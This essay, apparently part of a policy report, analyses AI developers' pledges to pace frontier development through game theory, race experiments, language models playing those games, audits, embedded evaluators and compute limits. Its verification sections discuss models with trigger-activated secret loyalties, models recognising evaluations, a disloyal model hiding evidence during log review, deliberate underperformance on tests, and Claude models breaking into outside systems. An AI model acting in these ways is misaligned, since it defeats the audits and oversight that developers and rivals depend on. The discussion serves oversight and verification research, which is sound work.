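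Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only once and for good, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. A firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. In their main numerical example, racing is extremely dangerous, with a hazard of 1 a year. If the average delay is two years, the formulas give these results:

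- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race forever.
- Above about 17%, stopping immediately remains possible, and the chance that two willing firms race forever falls as trust rises.

A pledge that raised a rival's trust from 5% to 12% would therefore make stopping possible, and one that raised it to 30% would make endless racing less likely. These percentages are low because the assumed danger is so great.

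Now suppose trust stays at about 8%. Both firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it is shorter than about 0.6 years, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a joint stop harder, while a large one could make it easier.

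### More than two firms

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk depends only on the most advanced firm. If this were also true with three or more firms, a single firm that raced above the threshold would expose everyone to the full danger, even if the others were careful, so a pledge to pace would have to cover every firm that could take the lead.

Agreement may still be possible with more firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, competition cannot push firms beyond a certain level of capability if they can observe each other perfectly, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that this limit also applies to larger groups. Once firms reach it, each knows that the others will see it stop and will want to stop too. But the argument assumes that every firm is rational and knows that the others are.

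Gan's model of competing laboratories gives a less favorable result. When two laboratories compete, each devotes 11% of its computing power to making AI more capable. The share rises to 50% with three laboratories and 95% with four, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. If one of three laboratories slows down alone, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

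However, each laboratory in Gan's model fixes its share in advance. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it cannot threaten to speed up if another breaks its promise, so Gan's result does not show that a conditional pledge would fail among three firms.

### When firms disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real estimates vary widely. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75%, Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

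These figures answer different questions, but suppose that each described the risk of an 18-month race. With the profit effects in the example, a 5% risk would fall in the low-risk region, 10% in the middle, and 25% and 75% in the high-risk region. Two firms could therefore respond differently to the same pledge. A firm that believed the 25% figure would want to pace, while one that believed the 5% figure would want to race even if it fully trusted its rival. Evidence that raised the second firm's risk estimate would do more to persuade it to pace than another promise from the first firm.

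The kind of risk matters as well as its size. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can eliminate the danger by waiting for the threshold to catch up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains forever at the highest level reached. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit from more capability is no greater than

(increase in hazard) / (*r* + current hazard).

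Suppose that *r* is 0.15 and another unit of capability would add 0.02 to the hazard. If the current hazard is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, and a firm that would gain 7% stops. If the current hazard is 0.25, the right-hand side is only 5%, and the same firm continues. It already expects to lose its future profits, so it has less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. If some of the danger from AI is permanent in this way, firms may become less willing to keep a pledge as the danger grows.

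### When safety progress depends on the firms

The safety threshold in the model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, developers do much of the safety research themselves, with computing power they could use to improve capabilities or serve customers. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much this research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A firm that promises to slow down until safety catches up therefore does not know how long that will take.

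To illustrate the problem, Gan imagines a regulator that promises both to limit the monthly risk to roughly 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. Without new safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months, even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to it. Development could last 30 months in total, which leaves some time to spare. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no division of computing power could keep both promises. A developer that pledged a risk limit and a release date could face the same conflict, even if it were sincere.

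Better safety research might also encourage firms to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, which has no such threshold, safer technology makes speed less risky. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the laboratories' original pace. But the laboratories would respond by raising the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. A pledge to do more safety work would still reduce the risk in this model, but by less than if the laboratories also promised not to speed up.

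## Pledges with penalties: simulations and experiments

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models work out their best plan in advance. Real companies often know too little to do that, and may copy a competitor that is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race among firms that learn this way. Firms may join a pledge to work safely, and those that join and then break it lose speed. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternatives.

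### A race among imitators

Two firms at a time race toward a prize *B*, which takes *W* rounds of safe work to reach. Each round, they split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe firm pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe firm pays nothing and advances *s* steps. With probability *r*, a disaster destroys everything an unsafe firm has earned.

In the main simulations, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. Leaving the prize aside, each firm earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe firm earns 0.6. The next table gives the row firm's average payoff per round including the prize, which matters far more than these amounts.

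| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Firm always unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − *r*) | 77 × (1 − *r*) |

From time to time, a firm compares its payoff with that of another firm in a population of 100. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−*β* × difference in payoff)],

where *β* measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. When *β* is 1, a firm copies one that earns 1 more than it does 73% of the time, and almost always copies one that earns 10 more. Occasionally a firm tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends on each strategy.

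Without any pledge or punishment, the result depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below about 34%, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones, and unsafe work spreads.
- Between about 34% and 78%, two safe firms earn more, but unsafe work still spreads because an unsafe firm beats a safe one to the prize.
- Above about 78%, safe work spreads without any help.

The boundaries are roughly 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. If *s* is 3, they are about 67% and 89%.

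### Why punishing every risk-taker can backfire

A regulator might respond by punishing all unsafe work. In the model, a punishment that reduces speed by 1 slows an unsafe firm from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe firm, so it can no longer win. Firms then work safely even when the risk is low.

At a 10% risk, the punishment lowers each firm's payoff by about a quarter, from the 69.3 that two unsafe firms would each earn to the 51 that two safe firms each earn. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because they count fast, risky work as useful innovation when it leaves the competing firms better off on average.

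The regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is above 34%. But it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and there is little evidence about either when a technology is new. By the time the evidence arrives, companies may have deployed the technology so widely that it is hard to control.

### Punishing only those who broke a promise

Han and colleagues propose letting firms choose whether to join a pledge to work safely. Before a race, each firm can offer to join, at a small cost per round, and the pledge takes effect only if both firms agree. A firm that joins and then works unsafely can be punished, but a firm that openly refuses to join cannot. These rules give five strategies.

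| Strategy | Offers to join? | If both join | If they do not both join | Punishes a breaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe | No |
| Independent safe firm | No | – | Safe | No |

When the risk is low, firms that openly take risks dominate. They earn more than firms that work safely, and nobody punishes them, so the pledge allows innovation that blanket punishment would have stopped.

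In the lower part of the middle range, punishing signers dominate. At a 60% risk, an unsafe firm earns 61 against an independent safe firm, more than the 51 it could earn by working safely. But if it refuses to join when facing a punishing signer, the signer works unsafely too and each earns only 30.8. Two signers earn 51 each, less the cost of joining. At higher risks, independent safe firms dominate because working unsafely no longer earns more than working safely.

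So the pledge that succeeds in the middle range is conditional. A firm that promises safety whatever its rival does earns only 0.6 against an unsafe rival, and such firms do well only when the risk is high enough to discourage most unsafe work anyway.

The effect of punishment also depends on how much speed the punisher loses. In one simulation, a signer gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from a pledge-breaker. The signer slows to 0.7 and the breaker to 0.5, so the signer still wins. In another, the signer loses as much speed as the breaker. The signer stops while the breaker continues at 0.5, and some pledge-breakers survive in the population.

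When risk is low, the pledge preserves more innovation than punishing all unsafe work does, if punishment is severe and places little burden on the punisher. At a 60% risk, the pledge also leads to less unsafe work than punishing all of it does, for most combinations of burden and severity. At risks of 75% and 90%, firms mostly work safely under either system.

Punishment can instead come from an outside institution, with similar results. However, a weaker punishment that slows a pledge-breaking firm only to the speed of a safe firm prevents less unsafe work in the middle range.

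### Detection, costs and harm to outsiders

In the model, each firm sees what its rival did in the previous round, so no breach goes undetected and no innocent firm is punished. Suppose instead that an institution either catches a breaker at the start of the race or never does. At a 60% risk, a breaker that escapes earns 61 against a safe signer, while one that is caught loses the race and earns less than 1. Keeping the pledge earns 51, so it is the better choice if the chance of being caught is above about 16%. At a 40% risk, a breaker that escapes earns 91, so the chance of being caught must be above about 45%. A pledge therefore needs better monitoring when the danger is smaller, because a breaker is more likely to survive and collect the prize.

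Han and colleagues assume that the institution operates at no cost, and they leave the question of how to minimize its costs to later research. They also assume that a punishment can slow a firm down during the race. Slowing a firm deters breaches better than fining it after it has won, but it is hard to arrange. They suggest damaging the public reputation of a firm that breaks its pledge or making the pledge a legal contract, but neither would necessarily slow the firm's research.

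For catastrophic risks, the model's most serious omission is harm to others. A disaster ruins only the firm that caused it, so "useful innovation" means risk-taking that pays off for the competitors. At a 20% risk, two unsafe firms together earn 21.2 more than two safe ones and cause 0.4 disasters on average. If the harm to outsiders exceeded 53 per disaster, about what a safe firm earns, it would outweigh the gain. A catastrophe that killed many people would do far more harm than that, so the freedom to refuse the pledge would be a weakness.

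The results hold when imitation is ten times weaker or stronger. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they may not have time to learn from one another's failures. The simulations are useful for understanding how a pledge with penalties could work, but not for predicting how often one would.

### How people behaved in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money, each as a company competing against one anonymous rival. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the decisions of 338, who had a mean age of 28.5. About 44% were South African.

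In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, with the same payoffs per round as in the simulations. Safe development advanced a player by 1.0 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, or nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

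Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe work. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%, and players chose unsafe work more than half the time at every level.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round two onward |
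|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players were not detectably safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how often they chose unsafe work. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose unsafe work more often than the other players, by about a third of a standard deviation.

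The rules may explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. Against a rival that always works safely, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that round adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10% when the maximum is 90%. A player who takes it can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both work safely throughout. But if both always work unsafely, each can expect only about 7. Players therefore had strong reasons both to take one small risk and to keep the two sides from answering each other's unsafe rounds with more.

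The researchers looked for patterns in how players reacted to each other only after their predictions had failed, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

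The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had worked safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices. A lead did not have this effect among players who had just worked unsafely. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

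The experiment did not test pledges, but Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments and monitoring among the additions future studies should try. If a rival's unsafe choice causes players to make one of their own, a pledge that prevented the first such choice could prevent several. However, the researchers warn that their analysis does not establish cause and effect.

### How language models played it

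Companies increasingly use AI for advice, so how language models play the race also matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play it against copies of themselves, with 60 records of play for each model. They compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds one to five |
|---|---|
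| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe work about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done.

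Some models also reacted to risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe work almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at all three risk levels.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company could therefore get cautious or reckless advice from the same model by changing a sentence in its instructions.

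A model can also produce plausible moves without understanding the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' choices may partly reflect confusion.

### When the other side makes a promise

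Neither race study let players make promises, so the best evidence on promises without penalties comes from the student experiments described earlier. Promises raised mutual cooperation by roughly 70 percentage points or more in Charness's assurance game, and individual cooperation by 23 points in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

Charness's result is impressive because his students needed a lot of confidence in their partners for cooperation to be worthwhile. A student who cooperated alone earned *x*, and the other payoffs were 90, 80 and 70. Cooperation was the better choice only if the student thought the partner's chance of cooperating was at least (70 − *x*)/(80 − *x*). That threshold is 67% when *x* is 50 and 88% when *x* is 0, compared with 50% in the earlier assurance game between two developers. Promises can evidently create great confidence among people who gain little by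 lying.

Han and colleagues also cite experiments in which commitments made people more cooperative. Chen and Komorita (1994) studied contributions to a shared good, and Cherry and McEvoy (2013) studied environmental agreements.

*GT-HarmBench* tests how language models respond to promises with and without penalties. Its current version contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, and a model advises each of the two parties on what to do. In one condition, the story adds that the other party has sent a private message saying it intends to take a particular action, usually the cooperative one. In another condition, the story adds that the other party has signed a binding contract to take that action, with independent monitoring and substantial penalties.

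Without any promise, the two parties reached the best total outcome in 62% of cases across six models and all types of game. Contracts raised this by 3 percentage points, the smallest gain among the five arrangements tested. A recommendation from a trusted mediator raised it by 31 points.

Announcements also made equilibrium outcomes more common by 8 percentage points, and contracts by 10. That is not always an improvement, because the equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is for both sides to race.

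Both kinds of promise backfired in the game of chicken, where each side wants to press ahead if the other will give way. Without promises, both sides pressed ahead in 6% of cases, which is the worst result for everyone. The rate rose to 26% after announcements and 38% after contracts, the more binding kind of promise. Many models responded to the other side's promise to give way by pressing ahead, which is the danger of a believed pledge described earlier.

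The size of the increase partly reflects the test's design. Each model was told that the other side had promised to give way, but not that its own side had. If a contract had bound both parties, neither could have pressed ahead without incurring a penalty. If it had bound only one, that party would have given way, avoiding a collision. The result therefore shows more about the temptation a one-sided pledge creates than about how often a real contract would end in disaster.

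### From players to companies

The percentages in these studies are weak evidence of how often companies would keep a pledge. Players in the online race competed for a £2 prize against a stranger they never met again, whereas an AI company competes for billions of dollars, has lawyers and shareholders, and will deal with the same rivals for years. Those continuing relationships could make a company more careful with its promises than an anonymous player, but the larger prize could make it less careful.

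The online race also differed from AI development in who could be harmed. A setback in the race hurt only the winner, so the loser had nothing to fear from the other player's carelessness. An AI catastrophe could harm every company, so each has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. No experiment described here combined a shared catastrophe, a pledge and a penalty, although developers face that combination.

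Some patterns of behavior in these experiments are more likely than the numbers to carry over to real AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players follow their rivals. This finding was exploratory, but it is plausible because, as they point out, people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments have often reciprocated both cooperation and betrayal. It suggests that a developer should make its restraint visible before a rival sees it take a risk.

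Results from language models apply to companies mainly where executives rely on such models for advice or let them make decisions, and even then the models' choices depend on how the situation is described. In *GT-HarmBench*, both sides cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas presented with a realistic story. When the same games were presented only as tables of payoffs, both sides betrayed each other about 91% of the time. An executive who asked a model whether to honor a pledge could get a different answer depending on whether they described the people at risk or listed the profits.

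## Checking whether a pledge is kept

In the online race experiment, each player learned after every round whether the rival had chosen safe or unsafe work. AI developers know much less about each other. They can see a competitor's products, but most of what pledges cover happens inside the company, and some of it would leave few traces even there.

### What outsiders can see

| Subject of the pledge | What outsiders can see | What they would need inside access to check |
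|---|---|---|
| A release | The date and how the public model behaves | Whether the promised tests came first |
| A training run | Chip purchases, data centers, electricity use | The size and purpose of the run |
| An internal capability | Hints, such as published results | Test results and how staff use unreleased models |
| A hidden loyalty | Almost nothing | Training data, code and records, which may not be enough |
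| An intention | Public statements and past conduct | Private messages and plans, which can change |

A pledge about releases is the easiest to check. If a developer promises not to sell a model above a certain level of hacking skill, anyone can test the models it sells. A pledge about training is harder to check, because a data center that is training a new model looks much like one that is serving customers. A pledge about internal capabilities is harder still. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pledge to pace development can collapse if rivals take long enough to notice such capabilities.

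Developers' intentions rarely become public in time to be useful. The emails OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2017 came out only in 2024, because of a lawsuit. Even someone who had read them in 2017 would have learned only what the founders wanted then, which is weak evidence of what they would want once they had AGI.

Pledges against lock-in are among the hardest to check because whether they are kept depends on hidden loyalties and intentions. A developer could break such a pledge while selling the same products and running the same data centers as before, so customers would notice nothing. The breach might consist of a few altered training documents, or a private decision about who can give orders to the most capable system. If the attempt at lock-in succeeded, the courts, regulators and competitors meant to punish the breach might no longer be able to.

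Audits can prevent a developer from using its models to take power only if they uncover the plan before the attempt. Suppose auditors have a 5% chance each month of finding a loyalty that a developer has hidden in its models. If the developer needs a year before it can use the models to take power, the auditors have a 46% chance of finding the loyalty in time. If it needs three months, they have a 14% chance. Rapid AI progress would shorten the time available to auditors, making a lock-in pledge harder to check even if they were just as skilled.

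A developer can make its pledge easier to check by tying it to actions that leave records. For example, it could require two people from different departments to approve every change to the training instructions. An auditor can then look for the approvals without having to prove that nobody is plotting, though two plotters could still approve each other's changes.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

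An audit for secret loyalties would probably start with how the developer made the model. Auditors would examine the training data, the code and the rules for rewarding the model's answers, and find out who had changed them. They would also need to confirm that the model in use is the one this training produced. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' files can show that the files are identical, but not that the original model has no secret loyalties.

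Next, the auditors would test the model's behavior. They might ask it to help a chief executive deceive the board, then make the same request on behalf of a stranger, and compare the responses. They could also study the model's internal workings for signs that it favors one person or is concealing something, though methods for this are still immature.

The behavioral tests could miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a secret phrase. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows about 2.6 × 10^26 eight-word phrases, so even a million random attempts would almost certainly not find the right one. A model might also have a loyalty with no trigger, slightly favoring one person's interests in close decisions where each choice looks like a reasonable judgment.

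The model may also recognize the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that it behaved differently. But good behavior is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere when it suspects a test, because a model with something to hide would then have a reason to behave well.

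Developers increasingly rely on AI to search records that are too long for people to read. In 2026, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records of its models' activity for security incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). This is a sensible way to find accidents, but it would be a poor way to find a secret loyalty, because a disloyal model could overlook the evidence against itself. Auditors would need to use a model from another source. They would also need to trace the suspect model's ancestry, since an earlier generation might have written some of its training data.

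Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk from deliberate tampering ("deliberately engineered misalignment") is low. The public version of that argument takes up less than a page of the 186-page report.

How much a clean audit should reassure a rival depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer's model has a secret loyalty. If the audit would find 60% of such loyalties, a clean result should lower the rival's estimate to about 2%. If it would find only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. Nobody knows what share audits of frontier models would find. Auditors could estimate it by having one team plant loyalties in test models and another team look for them, but they would learn only about the kinds of loyalty the first team had thought of.

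### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators stay with a developer, so they can see more than what it prepares for an outsider's week-long visit. Under the commitment Amodei made for Anthropic in September 2026, they are to check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them.

On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards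 exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The METR team has six members (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), and Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions.

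Anthropic can remove confidential information before publication, but METR is allowed to disclose that it has done so and whether the findings depend on the missing material. This right is useful because readers can give less weight to a conclusion if they know it depends on hidden evidence.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them, and that they are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the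 audit.

The objection that the evaluators lack authority is correct for now. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot expel them, whereas METR can do little more than report. But in an assurance game a rival needs only reliable information about the developer, and it would learn something if Anthropic suddenly expelled the evaluators. The evaluators' social ties to the developer therefore matter more than their lack of authority, because those ties could produce a lenient report that misleads the rival.

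The evaluator's financial interests raise a similar doubt. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that alarmed those businesses could cost it more than Anthropic's fee.

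Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps even before the evaluators reach a conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

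In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation on frontier AI. A law could resolve the objection about authority by giving evaluators a right to stay and a regulator to report to.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before the embedded team arrived. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic wrote its report, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

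The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

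If a model is judged safe because it can do little damage, the next model may not be safe, and the earlier assessment gives a rival little reason to trust the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

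The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

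Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. Its public report in August said AI had sped up research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

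This account shows how much can depend on wording when a developer judges its own position, though nothing in it shows that Anthropic broke a promise. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so two honest assessors could disagree about which side of the limit a company was on. A pledge would be easier to check if it required action whenever a developer could not show that it was well below the limit.

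### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

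The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. Outsiders cannot judge the two accounts without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI had authorized them to disclose.

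Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators, especially if they don't know what they are allowed to share. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to public authorities, and METR is not one. A developer that pledged to accept outside evaluation could remove much of the doubt by stating in advance what employees may tell evaluators and letting someone outside management decide disputed cases.

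### Why computing power is an incomplete measure

Many proposed limits on AI development count the computing operations used to train a model, because the number is precise and large training runs need so much equipment that they are easy to notice. The count is a less reliable guide to what the model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

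A developer that had promised to stay below 10^26 could therefore have released most of those models without breaking its promise. Outsiders might also have wrongly accused it of exceeding the limit, since Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models have typically been too high.

A fixed limit on training compute also allows more capable models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a little over two and a half years from now, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. To hold capabilities steady, developers would have to divide the limit by six every year, and nobody knows the rate precisely enough to write it into a contract.

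Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it to find better algorithms. A pledge that capped all the computing power a company used for research would miss less than one that capped only its largest training run.

The alternative is to measure capabilities directly, by testing what models can do or how much they speed up research. Capabilities are closer to what rivals fear, but they are harder to measure. A model might deliberately perform badly on a test, and as the METR reviews showed, a speed-up of "about two" can be hard to establish even for people with access to internal data.

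Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Amodei's definition of pacing has a similar problem. He wants companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe and evaluators to confirm that they did, but evaluators cannot do this until someone defines "adequate time". Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, would have evaluators spend less effort on checking companies' claims and more on producing evidence about how dangerous the systems are.

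### Checks between states

Governments that distrust each other can count chips even when they cannot rely on employee-like access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, so the agreement would keep new training below the scale of models that people use today.

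The coalition would first find the chips, using manufacturers' records, intelligence agencies, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to data centers, to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking, so that fewer inspections are needed. The coalition would not allow anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site.

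A rough calculation shows what that last limit would achieve. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but would be unlikely to complete one that the agreement prohibits. A hundred such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could reach 10^24 in two weeks, using about $50 million worth of chips. Spreading the work over many sites would slow it down considerably, but inspectors would still have to look for small sites as well as giant data centers.

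Chip monitoring also cannot reveal a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that would make AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. A few people can do such research with modest equipment, so enforcing a ban would depend heavily on informers and intelligence gathering. The distinction between training a model and running one is not clear-cut either. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and for much of that time the chips are running the model just as they would for a customer.

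Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. Under the plan, each country would also learn little about how the other meant to use the systems it was allowed to keep. For example, inspectors could not learn from counting the chips in a data center whether a model was secretly loyal to a head of state.

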